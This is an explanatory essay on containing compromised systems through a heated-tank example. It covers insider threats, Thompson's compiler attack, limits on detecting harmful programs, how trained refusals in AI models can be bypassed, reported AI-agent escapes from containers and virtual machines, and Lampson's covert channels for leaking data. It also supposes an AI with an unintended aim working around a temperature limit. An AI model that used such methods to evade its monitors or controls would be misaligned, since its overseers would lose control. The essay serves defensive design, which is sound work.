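# Can built-in software safeguards contain a compromised system, and why are layers added?

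## What is a software safeguard, and when is a system compromised?

A software safeguard is a limit or check, written in code, that is meant to stop a system from doing harm. Examples include a speed governor in a car and a filter on the commands that a program may send. Most of these safeguards exist to catch mistakes and breakdowns, and they may not hold when someone or something inside the system works against them. Computer security specialists have dealt with this problem for decades. Engineers in chemical plants and nuclear power stations have also faced it, and it now arises in a new form with AI models that operate software and machinery.

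### A heated tank

Suppose a closed steel tank of liquid has an electric heater. A small industrial computer, called a controller, reads a temperature sensor and switches the heater on and off to keep the liquid at a target temperature. Operators set the target from a control-room screen. The pressure in the tank becomes dangerous above 120°C, so the programmer has written a limit into the controller's code. The controller rejects any target above 120°C, and it switches the heater off if the sensor reports 120°C, whatever the target.

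HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for sites that handle dangerous substances, has separate names for these two jobs. An interlock blocks a command that could start a hazard. A trip detects that the plant has left its safe range and forces it back. HSE also expects protective systems to be "sufficiently independent of the control system", and on this tank they are not: the limit and the heating program run on the same processor. The limit is built in. (This is the cheap way to do it, since it needs no extra hardware.)

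Privilege is what a program or person may read, change or command. The control-room operator can change the target temperature but not the limit. The maintenance engineer can load new code into the controller, and so can change or delete the limit. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder write of permissions, such as permission to read or to write, and call the entity that holds them a principal. A principal exists inside the computer, typically as an account, so anyone typing under the engineer's account has the engineer's permissions.

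The trusted computing base of a safeguard is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the safeguard to hold. "Trusted" means that the safeguard fails if the part does. For the 120°C limit, the trusted computing base includes much more than the few lines of code that set the limit. It also includes the sensor and its cable, the table that converts the sensor's voltage into degrees, the processor, the operating system, the memory that stores the number 120, the relay that cuts the heater, and the laptop from which the engineer loads new code. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines the term a little more narrowly, as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system". The wider meaning is more useful because a thermometer that reads 40 degrees low defeats the limit, even though people wouldn't normally call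 it a protection mechanism. HSE similarly counts even the electricity and compressed air that a safety function needs as part of the safety system.

Isolation means restricting a program so that it can affect other parts of a system only through channels that something else controls. The plant's owners could move the 120°C check to a second small computer whose only input is its own sensor and whose only output is a switch in the heater's power line. Nothing that happened in the first controller could then rewrite the check. Saltzer and Schroeder use "complete isolation" for a stricter arrangement in which no information or control flows between compartments, but few useful machines could work that way. For partial isolation, programmers commonly use sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running untrusted code, and hypervisors, which are software layers that run virtual machines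 (simulated computers) and keep them apart.

Access control means rules about who or what may perform an action, with something other than the requester doing the enforcing. On the tank, a gateway in front of the controller could compare each request to load new code with a list of authorised engineers. (Computer scientists call a component that checks every request in this way a reference monitor.)

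A physical override forces a safe state without relying on the software it overrides. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure in the tank overcomes the spring. A thermal switch breaks the heater's circuit when heat bends a metal strip. The controller isn't wired to either device and has no command that would affect them. HSE gives relief valves as its example of "diverse technology", and advises plants to favour simple solutions over complex ones.

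### Adversaries on the inside

A system is compromised when some part of it now acts against its owners' intentions. Whether a safeguard still works depends on which part that is. If a hostile program has taken over the control-room screen, it can keep requesting 150°C, but the controller will reject every request because the screen is not in the limit's trusted computing base. If the hostile program is in the controller, it may be able to change the 120°C limit.

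The internal adversary is whoever or whatever directs the compromised part. It starts with every permission the part had. It may be an outsider who has taken over the part, a human insider with valid permissions, or an AI model that pursues an aim its operators did not intend. These adversaries differ in what they can access and what they know.

At first, an outsider can do only what the compromised component can do, but that can be enough. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, describe an attack on satellite television. When a customer stopped paying, the broadcaster sent a message over the air that told the decoder to disable the customer's smartcard. Many decoders contained a small chip that passed messages to the card, and hackers replaced it with one that blocked this particular message, which they could identify because it was not encrypted. The broadcaster's safeguard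 failed because it relied on a part that the adversary controlled. Attacks of this kind cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds. Outsiders usually lack local knowledge, however. Someone who has broken into the tank's controller over the network may not know which output drives the heater, or that there is a relief valve. Attackers who can buy the same equipment and take it apart at home, as the television hackers could, are better placed to learn such details.

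*Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2020 guidance for nuclear sites, lists access, authority and knowledge as a human insider's advantages, and notes that one or two of them may be enough. A manager at headquarters who can barely get into the plant might still issue a counterfeit delivery order. Insiders can choose the most vulnerable target and the best moment, such as a maintenance period. They can also work slowly, for instance by tampering with safety equipment long before the sabotage, or by removing nuclear material in amounts too small for the instruments to register. According to the guide, however, an insider who works by stealth would probably give up if identification became likely, and employers can vet people before hiring them. The guide also describes unwitting insiders, who click a malicious link and so give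 an outsider their access and permissions.

Now suppose that the owners connect an AI model to the controller and let it run the heating schedule. Developers do not write a model's aims line by line. Training shapes them, and they can differ from what anyone asked for. A model that training has pushed towards finishing as many batches a day as possible might treat the 120°C limit as an obstacle. The model can act only through what its operators have connected. If it only drafts advice, it can act only through the people who read it, but if it can load code, it has the maintenance engineer's privilege. In neither case can it turn a valve by hand. Its knowledge also has different gaps from the human insider's. It may have absorbed the manufacturer's manuals and much published security research, but its only information about this site comes from the documents and readings it receives. The IAEA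 relies partly on the prospect of being caught to deter people, but nobody can assume that this would deter a model.

### Faults and attacks

Engineers have long experience of limits that fail by accident. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms for describing how this happens. A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. On the tank, the fault could be a corroded cable, the error a reading of 80°C when the liquid is at 125°C, and the failure a heater that stays on.

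An attacker who splices a false signal into the same cable produces the same error and the same failure. An attack can even use the same physical process as a fault. Avižienis and colleagues mention warming a computer's memory with a hairdryer until the resulting errors let software break the security rules. So we can't tell a fault from an attack by the damage. They differ in how the cause comes to be in that place at that time.

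HSE lets a plant claim no better than one failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, for a controller that is not safety equipment. A random failure is unlikely to fall in the week when the relief valve is away for repair, but an insider who has seen the repair schedule can pick that week. The eleven-year figure covers faults such as corroded cables and worn relays, and doesn't measure how often somebody will attack. In his 2001 foreword to Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier contrasts "Murphy's computer", which must survive random errors, with "Satan's computer", which faces an opponent who wants things to "fail in the worst possible way at the worst possible time". He advises designers to imagine that opponent already inside the system.

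An attacker does not need to be brilliant. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters that found the great majority of real security failures came from people exploiting design and management blunders. In one prepayment electricity system, the designers had protected the amount of credit on each token but not the tariff code. Fraudsters could make tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per unit, which kept a meter running almost indefinitely. The equivalent mistake on the tank would be to protect the number 120 but leave the sensor's conversion table unprotected.

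Kevin Driscoll of the engineering company Honeywell disputed that accidents and attacks are so different. His message appears in *The Intertwining of Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2016), an exchange on a mailing list for system-safety engineers. He argued that where a system has to meet a failure requirement of 10⁻⁷ or lower (presumably per hour), its designers must allow for coincidences so unlikely that chance could also produce the worst thing a human attacker could do. A system correctly designed for safety would then already cover the attacks that affect safety. His argument has some merit, since a design that tolerates a sensor stuck at 80°C also tolerates an attacker who sends false readings over the sensor cable. But an ordinary tank controller falls far short of that standard, and Driscoll makes an exception for coordinated attacks on independent components. That exception is large,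 because an adversary who has time, access and a plan of the plant is well placed to coordinate an attack.

An AI model with an unintended aim is hard to classify in the taxonomy. Avižienis and colleagues reserve "malicious" for faults that people introduce to cause harm. Nobody intended the model's aim, so by origin it is an ordinary development mistake. In operation, though, the model comes close to what they call an intruder, a term that covers "humans and other systems" that try to exceed their authority. For anyone designing a safeguard, the model's behaviour matters more than the origin of its aim, because a model that can search for a way around a limit calls for the defences one would use against an attacker.

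### Defence in depth

Defence in depth is the use of several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. *Defense in Depth*, a short history by Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces this military idea to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who broke the front line would not break through. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) places the origin much earlier and says that several lines were meant to slow an opponent down, where a single strong line might give way.

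Nuclear engineers borrowed the language during the Second World War. At Hanford, in Washington State, the builders of the first plutonium production reactors feared an explosive release of radiation and set up what they called lines of defence, including sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. The last was a backup to the backup shutdown system, and using it would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have first appeared in 1958, in reference to Hanford's plutonium extraction processes. In 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

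Computer security adopted the idea later. In February 2000 the US Joint Staff, which serves the country's senior military commanders, issued a brochure that applied it to military networks and compared them to medieval castles with successive walls and ditches. The brochure warned that repeating the same method on every barrier may not work against a variety of attacks, so the methods should vary. Building redundant safeguards in different ways, so that they are less likely to share a weakness, is called diversity. Drouin and colleagues illustrate it with a ship. Four reasonably reliable engines are less likely to leave the ship adrift than one excellent engine, and a mixture of nuclear steam and diesel engines is safer still.

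"Defence in depth" is a long-used term, but Drouin and colleagues found that the NRC's own documents have not defined it consistently. It is unclear, for example, whether several copies of one system count as several layers. Soldiers devised defence in depth against an enemy, nuclear engineers adapted it mostly to guard against accidents, and computer-security specialists again use it against an enemy. Experience with reactor breakdowns therefore cannot simply be applied to computer security. Menon and Vidalis, who write on combining safety with cyber-security, list the priority given to diversity and redundancy among the safety practices that do not translate well.

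The argument for adding layers to a system that already has software limits rests on two claims. The first is that built-in software limits do not hold against a determined internal adversary. This claim covers limits that share a processor, a memory or an administrator with the thing they limit, as on the tank, and it could be true even if a check on a separate computer held up well. The second is that layers of different kinds do better, such as a coded limit together with a thermal switch, a relief valve and a rule about who may load new code. This depends on the layers failing separately. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. On the tank, an engineer who may load code into the controller and also holds the key to the thermal switch's cabinet could defeat both layers, even though they are different in kind.

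## Why can a compromised system not enforce its own limits?

### Three ways past the 120°C limit

Suppose an attacker has gained access to the maintenance engineer's account and loaded code into the tank's controller. Several times a second, the controller reads the sensor, converts the voltage to degrees, compares the result with the stored number 120, and switches the heater on or off. The attacker's code can write to all the memory these steps use.

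The crudest attack is to overwrite 120 with 200. An engineer who looks at the settings might notice that, so the attacker could leave the number alone and skip the check, by jumping over the comparison or by switching the heater back on just after it. Or the attacker could edit the conversion table so that 140°C comes out as 95°C. In that case nothing is wrong with the limit itself. The number is still 120 and the comparison still runs on every pass, but the heater stays on because 95 is less than 120. The control-room screen shows 95 as well. (The Stuxnet malware hid its sabotage of Iranian centrifuges behind false readings.)

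A check is only as reliable as its separation from what it checks, so guarding it with more code that the attacker can change does not secure it. Suppose the programmer adds a routine that sums the bytes of the limit's code once a minute and turns off the heater if the total has changed. The attacker can delete that routine too, or point it at a saved copy of the original code, which will always give the right total. A routine to guard the routine would have the same weakness. Each addition slows the attacker and may catch a careless one, but the last guard has to be something that the attacker's code cannot write to.

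A safeguard can be more or less separate from the system it limits. If the manufacturer burns the number 120 into a read-only chip, the attacker can no longer overwrite it but can still skip the comparison or falsify the reading. If the owners move the check to an isolated second computer with its own sensor, code in the first controller can't do any of these things. The attacker then needs another way in, such as the laptop the engineer uses to load code into both machines.

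Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) generalized this point. Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor needs correct and complete information about what the program is doing, which it lacks if the conversion table has been edited. It also needs isolation, so that the program cannot write to the monitor's rules or its record of past steps. And it must be able to stop whatever it is monitoring, which is sometimes impossible. His example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this by halting the program, because time keeps passing. The tank has a similar problem with heat. When the power goes off at 120°C, the heating element is still hotter than the liquid and keeps warming it, so even a perfectly isolated check has to cut the power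 early.

A check can be isolated from a program that runs on the same computer. Schneider and a colleague built prototypes that insert checks into a program's machine code before it runs, along with variables that only the inserted code can reach. The program cannot get around the check, even though they share a processor and a file. This works because a separate tool inserts the check, and Schneider notes that somebody has to trust that tool. The attacker's code on the tank went through no such tool. It runs with the engineer's privilege and can write anywhere in the memory it shares with the limit, so it can defeat the limit.

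### What a reference monitor needs

The US Air Force ran into this problem when it wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) gives the conclusions of an expert panel. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about a user with a legitimate account who writes a program to change the operating system and switch off its controls. Commercial designers had given little thought to such a user. They had assumed a benign environment and built controls to contain accidental violations.

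The panel favoured a reference monitor to check every request, and Anderson set three requirements for it. It must be tamperproof, since a check that users can alter protects nothing. It must always be invoked, because any program that runs without it becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

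Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell mainframe and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input or output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. The operating system as a whole could not meet the requirements either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to analyse completely. A number of test break-ins had also succeeded, which showed that the system was not protected against tampering.

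The tank's limit does no better. The attacker's code can alter it, and can also switch the heater without going through it. On size the limit seems to do well, since it is only a few lines long. But every other program in the controller that can bypass those lines belongs, by Anderson's reasoning, to the security machinery, so somebody would have to analyse all of that as well. (Researchers have since proved some very small operating-system kernels correct, so the size requirement is not a hopeless one.)

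Anderson saw little chance that retrofitted patches could secure an operating system already full of holes. His objection does not apply to a separate layer such as a switch in the heater's power line, which works however many holes the controller has. He also allowed that a Honeywell machine of the same family could run a secure query service if its users could submit queries but not write programs. The main risk he saw was that somebody might have planted a trap door, a hidden way past the controls, in the query program or the software underneath it.

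### When the building tools are corrupt

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that the computer runs. Someone checking whether the 120°C limit is sound will normally read the source. Anderson's panel already saw that this was not enough, and wanted developers either to certify that their compilers were free of trap doors or to check the compilers' output independently.

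In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) showed that a compiler can pass on things that the source code it compiles doesn't contain. The compiler for the programming language C was itself written in C, so each new version had to be compiled by an old one. Thompson first gave an innocent example. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to accept the symbol \v for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The programmer has to write 11 into the source once and compile it. After that, the source can define \v as \v, and the number survives only in the compiler's machine code.

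He then used the same mechanism for an attack, in these steps:

1. He altered the compiler so that it recognised the source of the Unix login program and added something while translating it. The finished program would accept either the user's real password or one that Thompson had chosen.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this. So he made the compiler recognise its own source as well, and insert both alterations into any new compiler that it produced.
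3. He compiled this version, installed it as the official compiler, and deleted both alterations from the source.

From then on, the source code of the compiler and the login program was clean, but every newly compiled copy of either was corrupt. In the tank example, the corrupt compiler would be on the engineer's laptop, where it could recognise the comparison with 120 and translate it as a comparison with 200. The owners could read every line of the controller's source, recompile it, and still have a controller that lets the tank reach 200°C. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code. He added that he could have used the assembler, the loader or the processor's microcode instead, and that such bugs get harder to detect at lower levels.

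Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed Thompson's attack. David Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that Thompson tried it on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on Thompson's lecture, someone noticed because a mistake in the attack made the compiler one byte longer every time it compiled itself.

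A common self-test does not detect a corrupt compiler. Developers compile the new source with an older compiler, then compile it twice more, each time with the previous result, and confirm that the last two results are identical. This catches many honest mistakes. But if the original compiler is corrupt, the corruption carries through every step, and the last two results still match.

Wheeler's method brings in a second compiler from elsewhere. Call the suspect compiler A and the unrelated one T. First, T compiles A's source code. The result, A1, will not have the same machine code as A, because T translates differently, but it should behave as A's source specifies. Next, A1 compiles A's source again to give A2. If A is honest, then A and A2 both came from the same source by way of compilers that behave alike, so they should match bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's alterations, A2 will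 lack them and the comparison will fail. (This is the case where A originally compiled itself. If a different compiler produced A, the first step uses that compiler's source.)

The comparison is easy, whereas deciding whether two different pieces of machine code do the same thing is extremely hard. Wheeler formally proved the method and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a small, maliciously corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler used in industry. To escape detection, an attacker has to corrupt A and every run of the test that anyone carries out, whatever compilers they choose.

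The method shows that A's machine code corresponds to A's source, not that A is harmless, so somebody still has to read the source, which may contain malicious code written to look innocent. The compilers must also be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. Still, Wheeler weakens Thompson's warning that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself. You can get good evidence about a compiler you did not write if you have another that the same attacker did not tamper with. That evidence comes from outside the corrupt system, which fits the argument from shared control.

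### Can a checker recognise a dangerous program?

In the cases so far, the adversary could tamper with the check. Suppose instead that the owners build a tamper-proof gateway that examines all new code for the controller and is meant to admit only programs that can never overheat the tank. Computability theory, the study of which problems computers can solve, shows that no gateway can classify every program correctly.

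Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, made an early argument of this type. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs with copies of itself. A perfect detector, D, would take any program and correctly return "virus" or "not a virus". Cohen described a program that runs D on itself and does the opposite of what D predicts. If D returns "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D returns "not a virus", it infects other programs, so it is one. D is wrong either way, so no perfect detector exists. In the tank example, the corresponding program would run the gateway's test on itself and overheat the tank only if it passed.

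A second proof, which does not depend on one contrived program, connects the question to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure answers this for every program. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, a 2017 essay by David Evans, shows that a perfect virus detector would contradict Turing's result. Evans adds a line that infects a file to the end of an arbitrary program P. The combined program reaches that line only if P stops, so a detector that could determine whether the combined program is a virus could also determine whether P stops, which is impossible in general. Because P might already be a virus, Evans first redirects everything it writes to a scratch copy of the files, which is thrown away afterwards.

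The proof does not depend on viruses, and the last line could instead overheat a tank or delete a payroll. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result: if some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it behaves that way. Rice's theorem applies to a program's behaviour, not its text, so it is still easy to check whether a program contains the number 120.

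Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They add a last line that harms humans to an arbitrary program. The program reaches that line only if everything before it finishes, so a perfect harm-checker could solve the halting problem, which no program can do. They extend this result to AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and conclude that containing such a machine is "incomputable".

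The conclusion depends heavily on the paper's definition of containment. The paper calls a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. Keeping the machine switched off would prevent all harm, but it doesn't count as containment because it also blocks harmless actions. The conclusion does follow from Rice's theorem under this definition, but people who want to know whether they can keep a machine from hurting anyone are usually asking for a weaker guarantee.

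### What the proofs leave open

The proofs show that a checker that always gives an answer must get some programs wrong, but they leave open which kind of error it makes. Evans points out that it is easy to build a detector that misses no viruses, by having it label everything a virus. Useful checkers are more selective. Cohen himself suggested flagging many harmless programs in order to catch most viruses. The tank's gateway could require each program to come with a mathematical proof that it respects the limit, check the proof mechanically, and reject any program without a valid one. It would turn away some safe programs, but it need never admit a program that breaks the limit as the proof defines it. Schneider describes existing systems of this sort, called proof-carrying code.

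Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions exist, and say that in the best case people would have to live with a small but positive error rate. But that rate covers both rejecting a harmless program, which is inconvenient, and accepting a harmful one, which may kill people. The theorem does not rule out a checker that makes only the first error.

The owners can also restrict what runs. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argued in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that an AI could in principle be designed not to run arbitrary subroutines. Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but engineers care about particular ones. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. On the tank, the gateway could refuse programs and accept only recipes, which are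 lists of temperatures and times with no loops. A recipe always ends, so the gateway can check all of it for a number above 120.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that restricted programs suit jobs like train scheduling, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change can't work within such restrictions. CSER replied that even an AI that outperformed humans at everything humans routinely do would not need to run arbitrary programs. CSER is right about the theorem, but the practical difficulty remains, because many AI models now write and run software as part of their ordinary work, and owners who forbid that give up much of what they are paying for. CSER also accepts that complex AI systems may be hard to predict in practice.

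Limiting what a program can affect avoids the need to predict what it will do. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a rule against writing to the first 512 cells of a disk, which the computer needs to start up. No advance check can tell, for every program, whether it will ever write there. But a monitor that checks each write just before it happens only has to compare a cell number with 512. In the same way, the owners of the tank could let an AI model send the controller only a whole number of degrees from 20 to 110. An engineer can test all 91 settings without any theory of the model's goals. Evans's scratch copy similarly protects the files from an unknown program without anyone having to judge the program.

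This approach is difficult because the designer must find every route by which effects get out. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if the designer has listed all the ways to send one, and some of those may be buried deep in the system. If people follow a model's advice, it has effects that no list of outputs will capture. The monitor must also be out of the program's reach, so separation is still necessary. I think separation is the harder of the two problems for a designer, because Rice's theorem leaves plenty of useful rules that a monitor can enforce, but none will hold if the adversary can rewrite the monitor.

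### Limits trained into a model

An AI model of the kind that might run the tank's heating schedule consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Developers train such models to refuse certain requests, for instance to help someone disable a safety system. A refusal can look like the work of a guard who inspects each request before the model sees it. In fact the refusal comes out of the same weights as everything else that the model does. (A developer may also run a separate filter on the model's inputs and outputs, but that is a different safeguard with its own separation.)

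Refusals do badly on Anderson's requirements. They are not tamperproof, because anyone who can retrain the weights can train them away. Whether the model refuses depends on all the text in front of it, not on a fixed step that compares the request with a list, so a request in unusual wording may get an answer that the plain version would not. And since any of the weights may affect the outcome, a complete analysis would have to cover the entire model. The checks that Schneider's prototypes inserted were also inside the program they restrained, but the program could not reach their variables, and training provides no such barrier.

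The effect on the tank depends on the adversary. An outsider who can only type messages to the model has to find wording that gets past the refusals, while an insider with access to the weights can remove them. If the adversary is the model's own learned aim, say to finish as many batches as possible, then the same training produced both the refusals and the aim, and it is an open question which prevails in a given situation. The refusals may well survive, since a model can have one bad aim and otherwise behave as intended. But if they don't, the owners have no independent component to rely on. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which programmers were supposed to build into every robot, assume among other things that an AI cannot override them by itself. Alfonseca and colleagues call that assumption flawed.

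This training is still useful when nobody is trying to defeat it, and it can catch hazards that the controller's limit misses. If a tired operator asks the model to run the tank at 150°C, the model can decline and explain why, and the request never reaches the controller. If the operator asks for a batch that combines two chemicals that react violently at 80°C, the controller will allow it because the temperature is below its 120°C limit, but a well-trained model may recognise the danger and refuse. Nobody has to foresee each hazard and write a rule for it. This matters most for requests in ordinary language, because nobody could list all the dangerous ones.

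Developers usually estimate how reliable refusals are by sending the model many test requests, including some from people who are trying to break it. Anderson distrusted this sort of evidence. By 1972, teams of hired attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried, but he wrote that if a team ever failed, the system's security would still be unknown. That is a little harsh, because owners can learn something from a thousand failed attempts about what will happen with the next ordinary user. They learn much less about whether the model behaves differently under some rare condition. Wheeler makes this point about corrupt compilers, whose attacks are triggered by very specific inputs that ordinary testing is extremely unlikely to include.

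## How well does software hold a compromised part from outside?

Suppose the tank's owners run two programs on a control-room computer. The scheduler uses an AI model to work out the heating plan, and the gateway forwards only whole-number settings from 20 to 110. If the scheduler turns hostile, the gateway might seem compromised too, because the two programs share a processor and memory chips, much as the 120°C limit shared a controller with the attacker's code.

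Each time a program reads or writes memory, a circuit in the processor looks up the address in a table and blocks the access if the table does not allow it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, fills in these tables, and the processor prevents ordinary programs from changing them. Even with a full copy of the gateway's code, the scheduler has no instruction that can alter the gateway.

The best reply to the pessimists is that the barrier doesn't depend on anyone predicting the scheduler's goals or intelligence. To get out, the scheduler needs an opening, such as a mistake in the kernel, a flaw in the processor, or a channel that somebody left in place. Intelligence helps it find openings, but a barrier with none would hold however intelligent the scheduler was. The number of openings depends largely on how much code the barrier relies on.

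### From processes to separation kernels

The lightest barrier is the process, a running program with its own memory table. A process must request everything else, such as files and network connections, from the kernel. Linux accepts several hundred kinds of request, and its source code runs to tens of millions of lines, mostly drivers for devices that any one computer lacks. If the kernel mishandles one request badly enough, a compromised process can run its own code with the kernel's privilege and rewrite the memory tables.

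A container is one or more processes that the kernel limits to a partial view of the machine, with their own files, network address and list of running programs. This hides most of what an attacker inside the container would want to reach. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a kernel mistake is as serious as it would be without them. The trusted computing base now also includes the container's settings, and an administrator in a hurry can easily give a container more privilege than it needs.

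A virtual machine has its own kernel. If the scheduler took over that entire kernel, it would still be inside a simulated computer, with the hypervisor underneath. The hypervisor handles fewer kinds of request than a full kernel. However, a simulated computer usually includes a simulated disk, screen and network card, so containment also depends on the code that simulates them. Minimal virtual machines leave out most of these devices. Many hypervisors also rely on an ordinary Linux kernel to run the physical machine.

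A separation kernel divides the computer into partitions and carries messages between them only where a fixed policy allows. It leaves files, networking and most device drivers to programs that run without the kernel's privilege, so it needs only about 10,000 lines of code. That is small enough to make the complete analysis that Anderson wanted feasible.

In two recent tests, AI agents tried to escape from containers and virtual machines, but neither test included a separation kernel. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 benchmark, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, found that leading models frequently escaped containers with common configuration mistakes, but none solved the hardest scenarios. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that in August 2026 an AI agent escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times but did not escape Firecracker,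 a minimal one. That difference is what one would expect if the amount of trusted code matters, but it comes from one engineer's trial, and Trail of Bits acknowledges that the agent might have escaped Firecracker with more time.

### Lampson's confinement problem

A barrier that stops the scheduler from changing other programs may still let it pass information to them. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that somebody else wrote. The operating system already stops the service from touching the customer's other files, but the customer also needs to be sure that the service will not pass the data to the service's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. He pointed out that poor work by the service shows in its output, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

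The service can leak data in obvious ways, such as saving it in a file that the service's owner can read or sending the owner a message. It can also use things that nobody built for communication. For example, the owner gets a copy of the customer's bill, so the service can encode a few bits of the data in the amount.

One of Lampson's examples uses file locks. Many systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. Suppose the service may read a file but not write to it, and the owner runs a second program that may write to it. The second program can't open the file for writing while the service holds it open, but can once the service closes it. The service can therefore signal a 1 or a 0 without changing the file's contents. With two more files, one to signal "bit ready" and one to signal "bit received", it can send any number of bits.

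The service can also send data by varying its load on the machine, which the owner's program detects as changes in its own speed. This channel is noisy, but information theory provides encodings that get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the load has any effect on the program's speed.

Lampson sorted these leaks into three groups. Storage channels use something that the service can write and an outsider can read, and he counted the file locks among them. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are outputs that the service is supposed to produce. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, were never meant to carry information. (Later writers use "covert" more widely, for storage channels too.)

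The simplest solution is to forbid a confined program to call any other program, including the operating system, but Lampson thought this "quite impractical". He proposed that a confined program should call only programs that are confined or trusted. The operating system, which has to be trusted, must then block every channel, and he doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. To block a covert channel, the customer specifies in advance what effect the service will have on the machine, and the operating system makes the service conform, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity. Because this can use a lot of computing resources, a customer who can tolerate some leakage may prefer to limit its rate.

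According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in a 1975 paper that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little penalty, but that closing the covert ones seemed to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty". Most systems since then have left some covert channels open.

The scheduler can't use a covert channel to raise the tank's limit of 110 directly. A covert channel needs a receiver that monitors for the signal, and the gateway doesn't, so slowing the computer down has no effect on the limit. The scheduler could still endanger the tank by leaking secrets. For example, if it finds the maintenance engineer's password and signals it to an accomplice, the accomplice can log in and load new code that changes the limit.

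### What the seL4 proof covers

A small kernel can still contain mistakes, and testing can't show that it has none. The seL4 kernel, developed by a research group in Sydney, is the best-known attempt to rule out mistakes by proof. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes it as the world's first formally verified operating-system kernel. It can serve as a separation kernel or a hypervisor.

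Programs on seL4 act through capabilities. A capability combines a reference to an object, such as a region of memory or a message channel, with a set of rights over it. The kernel stores the capabilities, so a program can't forge one. On the control-room computer, the scheduler could hold a capability to send messages to the gateway but none to access the gateway's memory.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) describes the proof's several layers. The developers first wrote an abstract specification, a mathematical account of what the kernel should do in response to each request. They then proved functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code can do only what the specification allows. A program called a proof assistant checked every step, so the result doesn't depend on a human reader to catch mistakes. The proof also rules out whole classes of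 common programming errors, including the buffer overflows that attackers have exploited for decades.

On some processors the proof extends to the compiled machine code, because a separate tool checks that the compiler's output matches the C code. The developers therefore don't have to trust the compiler, and Thompson's attack would fail against this one program.

A correct kernel could still be correct to a specification that lets programs interfere with each other, so the group also proved three security theorems:

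- **Authority confinement:** no component ever gains more authority than the access policy predicts, however the system develops.
- **Integrity:** whatever a component does, it can't modify data that the policy doesn't allow it to modify.
- **Confidentiality:** a component can't learn about another without permission, at least through the channels that the proof models.

The relevant theorem for the tank is integrity. If the scheduler's only authority over the gateway is to send it messages, then the scheduler can change only its own memory, the gateway's message buffer, and the record of whether the gateway is waiting or running. The number 110 is stored elsewhere, so the scheduler can't change it, however intelligent it is and whatever its aims. But the theorem doesn't cover the gateway's own code. A gateway that misreads an oddly formatted message could forward 150 to the controller even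 while seL4 works perfectly.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is unusually frank about the rest. The proof takes for granted about 340 lines of low-level assembly code (on ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up. It assumes that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. It assumes that the hardware works as the model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it, which an insider with a screwdriver could falsify. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor's tables, and the proof assumes that these are absent or behave themselves. The confidentiality theorem leaves out timing, so some of Lampson's covert channels survive even here.

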